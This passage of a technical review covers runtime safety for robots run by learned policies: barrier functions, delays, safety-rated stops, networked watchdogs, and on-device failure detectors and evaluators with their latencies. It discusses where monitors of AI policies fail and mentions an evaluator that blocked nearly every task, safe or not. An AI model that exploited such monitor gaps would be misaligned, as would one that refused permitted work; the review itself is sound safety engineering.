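where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. For $h$ to count as a control barrier function, the robot must always have at least one command available that satisfies the inequality. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, give a more general version, in which other increasing functions of $h$ can replace $\gamma h$.

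When the robot drives straight at the wall at speed $v$, its margin shrinks at the same speed, so $\dot h = -v$. The inequality becomes a speed limit:

$$v \le \gamma(d - 0.5)$$

A safety filter applies this limit while changing the policy's command as little as possible. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second and the policy commands 1.5 m/s. At 4 m from the wall the limit is 1.75 m/s, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 2 m the filter reduces it to 0.75 m/s, and at 1 m to 0.25 m/s.

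*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) briefly proves that such a rule works for a computer that acts in steps. If the filter runs 20 times a second, the robot can use up at most 2.5% of its remaining margin in each cycle. After $k$ cycles it has at least $0.975^k$ of the original margin left, which is never zero.

The robot must be able to brake hard enough for the chosen $\gamma$. Staying within the speed limit as it falls from 1.5 m/s requires a deceleration of 0.75 m/s², which this robot can manage. Doubling $\gamma$ would let the robot drive faster near walls, but the guarantee would fail because the robot can't brake at the required 1.5 m/s².

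Delay breaks the guarantee too, unless the filter allows for it. Suppose the robot approaches at 1.5 m/s and the filter treats each distance reading as current. If the readings are really one second old, the robot overshoots the half-metre line by about 12 cm before backing away. If they are two seconds old, it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. The filter can prevent this by subtracting the greatest distance the robot could have covered since the reading:

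| Possible age of the reading | Distance the robot may have covered since | Speed limit when the reading is 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 m/s |
| 50 ms | 7.5 cm | 0.71 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 75 cm | 0.38 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | Must stop |

With a half-second delay, the robot can't get closer to the wall than 1.25 m. Because the wall doesn't move, the robot can recover most of the lost speed by subtracting the distance it has actually travelled from the delayed distance reading. Sensors on its wheels measure that travel with almost no delay.

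Molnar and colleagues simulated a moving obstacle by having an automated car follow one driven by a person. The automated car's commands took a second to take effect, towards the upper end of the 0.5 to 1 second typical of passenger cars. A filter that ignored this delay failed even when the front car kept a constant speed. A filter that predicted where both cars would be a second later worked until the front car braked. The final version assumed that the front car might brake at 2.5 m/s² at any moment, and it stayed safe.

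That assumption allows for errors of 2.5 m/s in the front car's predicted speed and 1.25 m in its predicted position. The position error grows with the square of the delay, so a delay of 0.1 seconds would need an allowance of only 1.25 cm. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that such predictions also require an accurate figure for the delay. The designer therefore has to add more margin to account for jitter.

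### What makes a stop "safety-rated"

Industrial robots already have simple safety controllers. A protective stop halts the robot when, for example, someone breaks a light curtain's beam. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot according to the separation-distance formula. Force limiting keeps the force of any contact below the thresholds for injury.

Machinery standards define three ways to stop a machine. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An arm with spring-loaded brakes can safely use any of them.

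ISO 13849-1 sets out how reliable such a function must be, using five performance levels, from a to e, based mainly on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d requires a probability below one in a million, or fewer than one failure in roughly 114 years of continuous operation, and level e requires less than one in ten million. To justify a level, engineers must show how long the components last, what share of dangerous faults the system detects, and whether a single cause could disable both halves of a duplicated circuit. In a Category 3 design (the category describes the circuit, not the type of stop), no single fault can disable the safety function.

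Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give figures for an emergency stop from Siemens, their employer. The button and the safety computer together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. The last part of the emergency stop is a pair of contactors, heavy switches that can each cut the motors' power alone.

These probabilities cover hardware faults. The standard addresses software mistakes through rules for how engineers write and test the software, and those rules suit a short program that compares a distance with a limit much better than they suit a neural network. A performance level also doesn't show that the engineers chose the right safety function. For example, a light curtain rated at level e will reliably stop a robot when someone reaches in, but it won't prevent the robot from pouring bleach into a cup.

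### Sending a stop over a network nobody trusts

Safety standards allow parts of the safety chain to be off the machine and to communicate over a shared network. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2016), the standard IEC 61784-3, uses the "black channel" approach, in which engineers assume that anything could go wrong in the network and put all the protection in the devices at each end. A summary of the later edition by Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2021), lists the errors these devices must handle, including corrupted, lost, repeated, misordered and late messages. Sequence numbers, timestamps and checksums reveal most of them. If no valid message arrives in time, a watchdog puts the machine into its safe state.

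A network failure can then stop the machine unnecessarily, but it can't prevent a necessary stop. The watchdog's time limit is part of the response time in the separation-distance formula, because someone could step through a light curtain just as the network fails. PROFIsafe, a widely used protocol of this kind, can support functions up to level e, according to SEW-EURODRIVE's *PROFIsafe*.

The limits can be very short. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes portable control panels that send a sign of life every 4 to 8 ms, with watchdogs typically set below 30 ms. Whether a wireless network can keep up depends on its slowest messages. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, sent 10,000 safety messages over each of three networks in an ordinary office. These are the times with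 encryption on:

| Network | Average | Slowest message |
|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms |
| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms |

Beuster and colleagues conclude that private 5G allows a shorter watchdog timeout than Wi-Fi, although it is slower on average. The advantage is real but small, because the slowest messages on the two networks differed by only 17 ms, and a person walks less than 3 cm in that time. The test lasted just over eight minutes, with 10,000 messages sent 50 ms apart, and a factory that runs all year will see slower ones. The team has not yet tested the networks under heavy load.

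A black channel can deliver a remote model's result and confirm that it is recent and unaltered, but it does not make the result correct. Even with a perfect network, a cloud service would have difficulty reaching level d because of its servers and model.

Moving the check onto the robot doesn't solve that problem by itself. Ding and colleagues ran the program that receives stop commands on the computer of a Unitree G1 humanoid, but they gave the program no performance level because that computer isn't safety-rated. The certified parts of their system, a light curtain and a safety controller, were off the robot and communicated with it over wireless PROFIsafe.

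Halos for Robotics, which NVIDIA launched in June 2026, also puts part of the safety system off the robot. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the humanoid maker Agility Robotics was the first to use it. NVIDIA gives the example of a forklift that slows to a crawl inside a trailer because its sensors wrongly detect the walls and cargo as obstacles. When cameras in the building show that nobody is in the loading area, an off-board system switches off the forklift's on-board safety functions. It switches them back on if a worker enters or the camera images deteriorate, and it discards events that arrive too late. A processor with its own power supply and clock makes the final decision.

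Switching a protection off remotely is riskier than sending an extra stop command. If the message about the worker gets lost, the forklift's protection stays off unless the permission to switch it off expires automatically, as it would with a black-channel watchdog. NVIDIA's description covers lost camera connections but gives no response times.

### Rules that a large model writes in advance

A simple controller can enforce some semantic rules if a larger model translates them beforehand. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, did this for laboratory robots. Their system takes a written rule, such as one against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient in bleach), and fills in a form:

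| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

A conventional program turns the form into a monitor. Whenever the robot is about to pour, the monitor looks up both containers' contents in a table of incompatible substances. No language model runs while the robot works, so the check needs little computation, though the team doesn't report how long it takes.

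Translating rules into conditions a monitor can check is the weak point. Yang, Ji and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples derived from 203 rules and tested it on rules from sources it hadn't seen. In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when the robots' monitors used the model's translations from before training, and 23.8% when they used those from after. These figures don't show how much monitors help compared with having none. The trained model reproduced the exact condition in only 23% of cases. It did better at identifying which actions a rule applied to, which is often sufficient to trigger the right check.

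Even monitors built from perfect translations would miss some hazards. In a set of 70 unsafe scenarios, monitors built from the trained system's translations caught 41, and monitors built from human-checked translations caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards that none of the system's monitor types covered, such as reactions that give off heat. The human-checked monitors also raised false alarms in 4 of 30 safe scenarios.

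All these tests took place in simulation, where the program always has a correct record of what each container holds. A real robot has to find this out. In the bottle example from earlier sections, a remote model could do the slow part of the semantic check by reading the label while the robot crosses the room and adding "bleach" to the robot's records. A local rule could then block the pour immediately, even if the network had since failed.

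Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, used a large language model to turn ISO 13849-1 into a rule for keeping a robot away from people:

$$d(t) \ge v_{max}T_{stop} + d_{offset}$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance to the person, $v_{max}$ is the maximum speed at which the gap can close, and $T_{stop}$ is the time from the camera image to the stop signal. The team suggests setting $d_{offset}$ to 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. Two inexpensive boards, each with a Rockchip RK3588 chip, run the same person detector and apply the rule independently.

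Over 10,000 cycles, the boards' average delay was 35 to 40 ms, depending on the scene, and the longest was 58 ms. Each board keeps only the newest camera frame. The boards also monitor each other. They detected a stuck AI processor in 2 ms, a drop in voltage in 38 ms and a missing heartbeat in 52 ms. Restarting a board took about 40 seconds, during which the other ran alone.

Detecting a faulty sensor took two seconds, because the designers chose a long threshold to avoid false alarms. If the fault affected both boards, a person could walk 3.2 m in that time. Duplicating the boards also gives little protection against detector mistakes, because both boards run the same detector. The team measured how quickly this function responded, but not how often it missed a person.

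The rule can set too short a distance because it leaves out how far a person walks while the robot is braking. Suppose the robot from the separation-distance table approaches at 1 m/s and needs 0.43 seconds to brake, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With a delay of 58 ms, the rule requires about 0.47 m. The separation formula requires about 1.05 m before allowances for sensor errors, mainly because it includes the person's movement during braking. A local controller would reliably enforce the shorter distance every 58 ms or faster, so engineers need to check the model's output, as the team intends.

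Huang and colleagues also tested models that look for unusual objects and behaviour. These ran on a workstation and averaged 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of objects, the score was 0.45. The team presents the system as a step towards level d but doesn't claim certification.

### Wrong readings and missing facts

A filter can compensate for sensor errors only if the designer knows how large they can be. In another of Molnar and colleagues' simulations, the automated car overestimated the front car's position by 1 m and its speed by 1 m/s. The filter calculated correctly but still let the car get too close. Designing the filter to allow for errors of up to 1.4 m and 1.4 m/s kept the car safe. But if a delivery robot's laser passes through a glass door, the error is the distance from the door to the next solid object behind it. Even with its safety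 filter working as designed, the robot would reach the glass at full speed.

The mathematical model behind the proof can be wrong too. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor may brake at only half that rate on a wet one, which doubles its stopping distance. Designers can assume the worst floor, but then the robot has to move more slowly than necessary on every other floor.

The same controllers have no information about what things mean unless someone has put it in their records. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which guardrails cover either many situations weakly or a few strongly. A barrier function covers a few strongly. It will keep a robot holding a knife 0.5 m from a wall, but if the designer measured that margin from the robot's body, the blade can still swing well inside it.

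### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Cutting the power makes a walking humanoid fall. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because the usual standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. Their G1 instead receives a command to halt and stay balanced with its motors on. They tentatively compare this to a Category 1 stop, though leaving the power on afterwards is closer to Category 2.

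A humanoid robot on stairs may be unable to stop immediately and keep its balance. Suppose it is carrying laundry downstairs and has one foot in the air when a child appears below. It has to finish the step before it can stand still. If that takes 0.6 seconds, the child can walk another metre, and the designers have to include those 0.6 seconds in the stopping time.

The backup also depends on the robot's balance controller, which is often a learned policy. Simplex requires a trusted backup, but nobody has proved this one safe. Ding and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely, so that it can intervene in time. The network outputs a probability, which certifiers can't treat as a guarantee.

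Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) offer a partial solution in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their monitor checks the backup's plans while the machine is running, so nobody has to prove in advance that the backup always works. They proved the method safe and used it to prevent collisions between simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. The monitor still needs a good model of how the machine moves, which is harder to get for a foot landing on the edge of a carpeted stair than for an aircraft in open air.

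A safe state can be something other than a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane's backup controller can fly it in circles and a spacecraft's can put it in a safe orbit. A humanoid might sit down or hold a handrail, if its designers could show that it can do so reliably from every point in a step. It can also check that stairs are clear before it starts down them, while standing still is safe and there are several seconds to wait for a remote model's output.

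## How can an evaluation model be made to run on the machine?

Developers can fit a learned evaluator on a robot by making it very small, reusing the policy's calculations, or limiting a larger model to a one-word answer. The fastest evaluators add less than a millisecond and can detect that a task is going wrong. A model that can recognise a danger in a task that is going well, such as a robot pouring bleach into a cup without spilling, takes at least a hundred times as long.

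### Signals from the gripper and motors

When a gripper closes on a cup, the cup stops the fingers before they meet and the motor has to push harder. If the fingers close all the way with little load, the robot has missed the cup. *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis, describes a monitor called Failure-Aware Recovery (FAR) that compares what the queued actions require the gripper to do with the motor's actual load and position. If the two disagree, FAR discards the queued actions, makes a short recovery movement and asks the remote policy for a new action chunk.

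In tests where scripted human interference forced the gripper to miss, FAR raised task success from 32% to 100% with π0.5 and from 40% to 82% with SmolVLA, a smaller VLA. It needed no extra sensors or learned model and added negligible latency. The interference caused the kind of fault that FAR is designed to detect, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

Force readings can be ambiguous in other tasks. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a plug meets resistance both when it slides into a socket and when it hits the panel beside it. The robot's controller therefore runs a small neural network with 128 units that takes in the recent history of forces and movements. The controller confirms a failure only if the network's score stays above a threshold for a set interval. This wait prevents false alarms from brief force peaks, but it uses up some of the time available to react.

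### Reading the policy's own features

A VLA turns its images and instruction into internal numbers, called features, before it produces movements. *SAFE* (2025) found that when a VLA is failing, its features tend to fall in the same region, even across quite different tasks. It therefore trained a network of one or two layers to turn the features into a failure score. Because the VLA has already computed the features, the network adds less than 1 ms.

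Another approach is to have the policy propose several action chunks for the same image and measure how much they differ. A wide spread suggests that the policy is uncertain. However, generating ten proposals instead of one on a desktop graphics card took 1.5 times as long with π0 and 2.2 times as long with a related model, π0-FAST.

The table compares these methods in simulation, on tasks that the detectors hadn't encountered in training. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (Some methods work with only some of the policies, so small differences mean little.)

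| What the detector uses | Extra computation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's features, through a small trained network | Under 1 ms | 0.78 |
| Distance between the current features and stored ones | A search through the stored features | 0.74 |
| Disagreement between consecutive action chunks | One comparison | 0.74 |
| Spread of ten proposed action chunks | 50% to 120% more policy time | 0.71 |
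| The policy's confidence in each output token | Almost none | 0.62 |

The slowest method in the table is therefore not the most accurate. Even with the best score, 0.78, a successful run looks more suspicious than a failed one over a fifth of the time.

SAFE needs examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. It also learns from runs that are each labelled only as a success or failure as a whole. Park, Li and colleagues object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that applying such a label evenly to every moment of a run obscures when things went wrong.

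*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes failure detectors built without any examples of failure. The best one learns what the robot's observations look like in successful demonstrations and gives high scores to observations that would be unlikely in them. It took 33 to 40 ms per step on a workstation graphics card, while a method that compares 256 proposed action chunks took 1.45 seconds.

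The average of the detection rates for failures and successes was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use the best detector for each test, and an operator couldn't know in advance which one that would be. Suppose a robot attempts 200 tasks a day and fails at ten. A detector that catches 75% of failures and wrongly flags 25% of successes would give seven or eight correct alarms a day and about 48 false ones.

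Both teams set their alarm thresholds with a method called conformal prediction. They record the scores from successful runs and set the threshold so that a chosen share of successful runs stays below it throughout the task. The threshold can change during the task. With a share of 95%, at most about one successful run in 20 should cause a false alarm, provided that new runs resemble the recorded ones.

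Alarm thresholds set in one set of conditions may not work in another. When Xu, Nguyen and colleagues gave a real robot a towel of a new colour, or crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, some detectors flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better. A household robot might therefore need to record successful runs in each new home before its alarms became useful.

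### A fast calculation can still give a late alarm

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined two cheap detectors and raised an alarm if either exceeded its threshold. The first compares the policy's features with those from its training data:

$$s = \max_k\,(f_k-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(f_k-\mu_k)$$

Here $f_k$ is the list of features behind the $k$th movement in the action chunk, $\mu_k$ is the average of those features in training, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how they normally vary. A deviation therefore counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. The second detector compares the unused end of one action chunk with the start of the next, because a policy whose planned movements keep changing is probably failing.

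Running both detectors raised π0.5's latency from 77 to 78 ms on a desktop graphics card. In tests of π0.5 and another VLA on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each, the combined detector scored between 0.63 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

Computing a score is only part of the delay before an alarm. The second detector smooths its score to ignore occasional changes of plan, giving 90% of the weight to the previous score and 10% to the latest comparison. If the policy suddenly becomes inconsistent, the score takes seven action chunks to get halfway to its new level. That is 2.8 seconds with a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, as in the robot arm from earlier sections, so a designer who budgeted 1 ms for this evaluator could underestimate the delay by a factor of thousands. A severe inconsistency would trigger the alarm sooner, and the first detector doesn't use smoothing.

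The robot's response to an alarm also matters. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) adds a failure detector with less than 1% as many parameters as the policy. When the detector predicts a failure, the arm retraces its recent movements and tries again. On the longest group of simulated tasks, this reduced failures by 19% to 48%. Retracing doesn't put a dropped cup back on the table, though, and the arm could hit a person who has since moved into its path.

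### Sharing features means sharing mistakes

A detector that reads the policy's features saves time because it doesn't have to process the image again. But if the policy mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, its features will probably describe an open doorway, and the detector has no other information about the door. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the policy's features and action chunks both look normal. They say the detector can't be the only safety check for robots working near people.

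Suppose a policy makes ten dangerous mistakes in every thousand movements. An evaluator that misses 20% of them leaves two undetected. An evaluator that shares the policy's features and misses 60% leaves six undetected, even if both evaluators perform equally well on a general test.

Some checks that look independent of the policy also use its features. *ProbeAct* (2026) detects a missed grasp by checking whether the object moves with the gripper, but it gets the object's position from the policy's features. The check can therefore be wrong if those features misrepresent where the object is.

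As a compromise, the failure detector in *RAFAIL* (2026) processes its own colour and depth images but also uses the policy's estimates of how far the task has progressed and which relationships between objects matter. It can therefore detect things that the policy's features leave out, although a wrong progress estimate could still cause errors.

All these detectors are also built to predict whether the task will fail, so better features wouldn't help them catch harm caused by a task that succeeds. For example, if a robot is told to pour from a bottle into a cup and the bottle contains bleach, pouring it without spilling counts as success.

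### Comparing the scene with normal ones

A separate model can check whether anything about the scene is unusual. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, stored observations from a robot's normal operation as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what something means, so similar scenes have similar embeddings. The simplest version of their detector compares the current embedding $e_t$ with every stored embedding $e_i$ and finds the closest match:

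$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If even the closest match is poor, the score is high and the detector reports an anomaly.

The embedding model can be small. One with about 120 million parameters ran 20 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies roughly 18 seconds per GPT-4 answer. The embedding detector also spotted anomalies better than GPT-4 reasoning step by step, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models.

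Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of the stored scenes counts as normal. If that share is 95%, the detector flags 5% of ordinary scenes, which at 20 checks a second is an average of one false alarm every second. A share of 99.9% would reduce this to one every 50 seconds, but the detector would miss more real anomalies. An anomaly may also be harmless, such as a Christmas tree that a robot has never encountered before and should probably go round.

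### A one-word verdict from a larger model

A robot can judge whether an unusual scene is dangerous by using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Some of these models are good at recognising what a robot has done. In *FRAMES* (2026), a monitor using images from several cameras caught 48 of 50 failures by a humanoid robot and accepted 46 of 50 successes. It detected every case in which the robot picked up the wrong object, without being given the objects' names.

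Results are worse across a wider range of robots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 real attempts at tasks from 14 sources. Vision-language models averaged 77% across failures and successes, and models fine-tuned (trained further) to detect robot failures did worse than general-purpose ones. Fine-tuning may still help with a narrower task. *I-FailSense* (2025) trains a vision-language model to recognise when a robot is not doing what it was instructed to do, a mistake that earlier detectors mostly did not address.

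These models are slow on a robot because they write their answers one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. The shortest possible time per token is therefore

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{8B}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bits that store each one, and $B$ is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, list the Jetson Thor's bandwidth as 273 gigabytes (GB) a second, which gives these times:

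| Model | Data read per token | Time per token | 20-token answer | 200-token explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 8 bits | 7 GB | 26 ms | 0.5 s | 5.1 s |
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 13 ms | 0.26 s | 2.6 s |
| 2 billion parameters, 8 bits | 2 GB | 7 ms | 0.15 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 billion parameters, 4 bits | 1 GB | 4 ms | 0.07 s | 0.7 s |

A measurement from the same study suggests that these times are realistic. VLA-0, a VLA that outputs its movements as text, has 3.75 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 7.5 GB. The formula gives a minimum of 27 ms per token on the Thor, and the model generated 208 tokens in 6.2 seconds, or about 30 ms each.

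The fastest option is to ask the model for a single token. The model assigns a probability to every possible first token, so a program can compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" without waiting for a sentence. Developers can also require a higher probability of "safe" for riskier actions.

Even a one-token verdict takes longer than the time per token in the table, because the model must first process the image and the question. The speed of SimpleVLA-RL, a VLA with 7.5 billion parameters, is a rough guide to the total time, because it produces all its movements in one pass through the network, which is about the same work as a one-token verdict. It took 129 ms on the Thor with one camera image. A similar model took 250 ms with two images.

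A one-token verdict would be fast enough for the hospital delivery robot from earlier sections, which has 0.58 seconds to react. With 50 ms for the camera and 129 ms for the model, the answer arrives in about 0.18 seconds, or 0.31 seconds if the hazard appears just after the model has started on an earlier image. A 20-token answer takes about 0.67 seconds, which is too long. But a model limited to one token can't reason in writing before it answers or give the operator an explanation.

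### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide to speed

Xu, Tan and colleagues timed 18 open VLAs on the Thor and on a computer from AMD, another chipmaker. They divided each run into seven stages, from preparing the image to sending out the movements. They tested one model with two methods of producing movements, so there were 19 configurations. These are some of the results on the Thor, without optional optimizations:

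| Model | Parameters | How it produces movements | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Refines a whole action chunk in several steps | 77 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Same | 119 ms |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 7.5 billion | One pass | 129 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | Refines a whole action chunk in several steps | 405 ms |
| MolmoAct2 | 5.4 billion | Same | 553 ms |
| MolmoAct2, other method | 5.4 billion | One token at a time | 1,275 ms |
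| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | One token at a time | 6,293 ms |

Latency depended much more on the number of passes through the network than on the number of parameters, which explained only 9% of the variation on the Thor and 15% on the AMD computer. VLA-0 has about half as many parameters as SimpleVLA-RL but took 49 times as long, because it needed 208 passes instead of one. The number of parameters still determines the minimum time for each pass, so a smaller evaluator is faster if it writes the same number of tokens.

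The same applies to models that reason before they act. DeepThinkVLA took 2.4 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning and 142 ms with reasoning switched off. The researchers didn't test how well the model performed without reasoning, and they caution that such shortcuts need their own evaluation.

Better software can also make a model faster. Xu, Tan and colleagues reduced π0.5's latency on the Thor from 318 to 44 ms, using a slightly smaller workload than in the table. They compiled the model into a single program, replaced its general-purpose software with a specialised version and stored some of its parameters in fewer bits. Pohland and colleagues measured a slower 60 ms on a remote A100, excluding network time. The comparison is uneven, because their model computed longer action chunks and an A100 would also benefit from better software. The fastest software supports only two of the 18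 models, so someone who builds an evaluator from a different model can't expect the same speed.

As the neural network gets faster, other work takes up a larger share of the total time. Preparing images and text on the CPU accounted for 12% of GR00T N1.7's latency before optimization and 39% after. A third of that preparation time was spent waking up idle parts of the processor. Slow image-resizing code can therefore make an evaluator miss a 50 ms deadline.

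### Distillation and quantisation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". To make an evaluator, developers could have a large remote model judge a million recorded robot scenes and then train a small on-device model to give the same judgments. The student is usually less reliable in situations unlike those in the recordings, and it learns the teacher's mistakes.

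Distillation can also reduce the number of steps. *Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, trains a student model to produce movements in two steps, where its teacher takes at least ten. Xu, Tan and colleagues found that each such step in π0.5 takes 14.7 ms on the Thor before optimization. Going from ten steps to two would therefore save about 118 of the model's 405 ms. Habilis-β uses the time it saves to update its movements more often, but that time could go to an evaluator instead.

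Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces a model's size, and the time needed to read it, by up to three-quarters. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (Singh, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) tried quantisation with a policy of 53 million parameters on a Jetson Orin Nano, an entry-level robot computer. Two small arms had to pick up a beanbag together.

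| Version | Average latency | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 114 ms | 19 of 20 |
| Optimized, 16 bits | 17.9 ms | 18 of 20 |
| Optimized, 8 bits where possible | 12.7 ms | 19 of 20 |

Halving the number of bits should make a model at most about twice as fast to read, but the 16-bit version was over six times as fast, so most of this improvement must have come from something else, probably the optimized software. The 8-bit version was barely smaller than the 16-bit one, because the conversion tool left all 145 of the model's transformer layers at higher precision. Developers therefore need to measure a compressed model instead of assuming that converting it to 8 bits halved its size.

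This policy didn't need the extra speed because it planned ten seconds of movement at a time. An evaluator checking every new image at ten images a second would have to answer within 100 ms, so the 114 ms version would fall behind.

Compression can also change a model's answers. For π0.5, Xu, Tan and colleagues found that the 8-bit version's movements were almost identical to the 16-bit version's, while the 4-bit version's sometimes differed noticeably. Compiling the model occasionally switched a gripper command between open and closed. An evaluator's verdict could flip similarly when a case is close to the threshold, so developers should repeat their safety tests on the exact version that will run on the robot.

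### Competing with the policy

The policy and the evaluator have to share the robot's processor. Suppose a robot runs the optimized π0.5 policy five times a second, at 44 ms per action chunk, and a one-token evaluator five times a second, at 129 ms per run. Together they use 865 ms of every second, which just fits. If the robot needs ten action chunks a second, the total rises to 1,085 ms and both models fall further behind every second.

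The evaluator can delay the policy well before the processor is fully loaded. If the models take turns and the evaluator has just started, the policy has to wait 129 ms before starting its own 44 ms of work, so the robot takes almost four times as long to respond. If the evaluator writes a 200-token explanation without interruption, the policy could wait five seconds. Letting the policy interrupt between tokens would reduce the wait to about 26 ms.

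Running both models at the same time doesn't avoid the problem, because they also share memory bandwidth. Generating tokens can use most of that bandwidth, and the steps in which the optimized π0.5 refines its movements use more than half. Reserving part of the processor for one model, as Pohland and colleagues did on a remote GPU, protects that model's timing but leaves less of the processor for the other. For an urgent check, the evaluator should probably have priority, since a robot can stop if its next action chunk is late.

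Memory can run out too. On the Orin Nano, the cameras, the policy and its intermediate results share 8 GB of memory. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator at 8 bits would take up almost all of that, while a 2-billion-parameter one at 4 bits needs about 1 GB. Handling camera images also uses computing resources that the models need. When Singh and colleagues stopped their software from making unnecessary copies of each image, the peak load on the busiest processor core fell from 98% to 77% and the longest delay fell from 117 to 102 ms.

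### A fast detector and a slow judge

Robots can avoid running a large evaluator all the time by using a cheap detector to decide when they need it. Sinha and colleagues used their embedding detector in this way, for example on a delivery drone whose landing site might be covered in burning debris:

1. Before the flight, engineers define several recovery regions, such as a nearby field where the drone could land.
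2. Throughout the flight, the planner computes a route to the destination and a route to each recovery region. It moves the drone only in ways that keep all these routes possible for another $K$ time steps, the longest the slow model should take to answer.
3. The fast detector compares each new observation with the stored normal ones.
4. If it finds an anomaly, the slow model receives a description of the scene and decides whether there is a danger and, if so, which recovery region to use. Meanwhile, the drone keeps flying.
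5. When the answer arrives, the drone either continues to its destination or takes the recovery route, which is still available.

The model can be slow because the planner allows for its delay. Suppose the hospital robot moves at 1.5 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and uses a model that takes up to two seconds to respond. If something strange appears 5 m ahead, the robot can continue at full speed while it waits, because it would travel 3 m in that time and need another 1.1 m to stop. If the object is only 3 m ahead, the robot has to slow to about 1.1 m/s at once so that it can still stop in time.

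The slow model can run on the robot or remotely, but the guarantee holds only if the model's delay never exceeds $K$ steps. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a simple field test can show the upper limit of typical network latency. That seems optimistic, because a short test can miss the rare long delays that would break the guarantee. A watchdog that starts a recovery route if no result has arrived after $K$ steps would fix this, but it would also cause some unnecessary landings.

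Later systems have applied the same division of labour to robots that handle objects. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) continuously prompts a model for a short verdict on whether the current step is succeeding, in a format that prevents long reasoning. If the model reports a failure with high confidence, the robot stops and a slower model identifies the cause and chooses a remedy, from repeating the movement to making a new plan. Seligmann and colleagues describe two related designs. Sentinel combines a check on the consistency of action chunks with a vision-language model that answers questions about video, and FIDeL uses a vision-language model to filter the anomalies that a visual detector finds.

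Stopping while the slow model runs is simpler than keeping several routes open, but a drone or a humanoid on stairs needs something closer to the original multi-route design.

The slow model can help only if something triggers it. A bleach bottle on a kitchen shelf looks like many other bottles, and picking it up is an ordinary movement, so a fast detector that flags unusual scenes may never raise an alarm. To catch hazards like this, developers can have the robot call the slow model at fixed points in a task, such as whenever it is about to pour a liquid, as well as when the fast detector raises an alarm.

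## How much judgement is lost with a faster evaluator?

Faster evaluators tend to miss more dangers, but neither speed nor size predicts the loss of judgement well. In a comparison of six evaluators for household robots, a classifier that took well under a second prevented more than half of the harm, while the slowest evaluator blocked nearly every task, safe or not. An evaluator that runs many times a second needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, and lowering that rate can use up the time a faster model saves.

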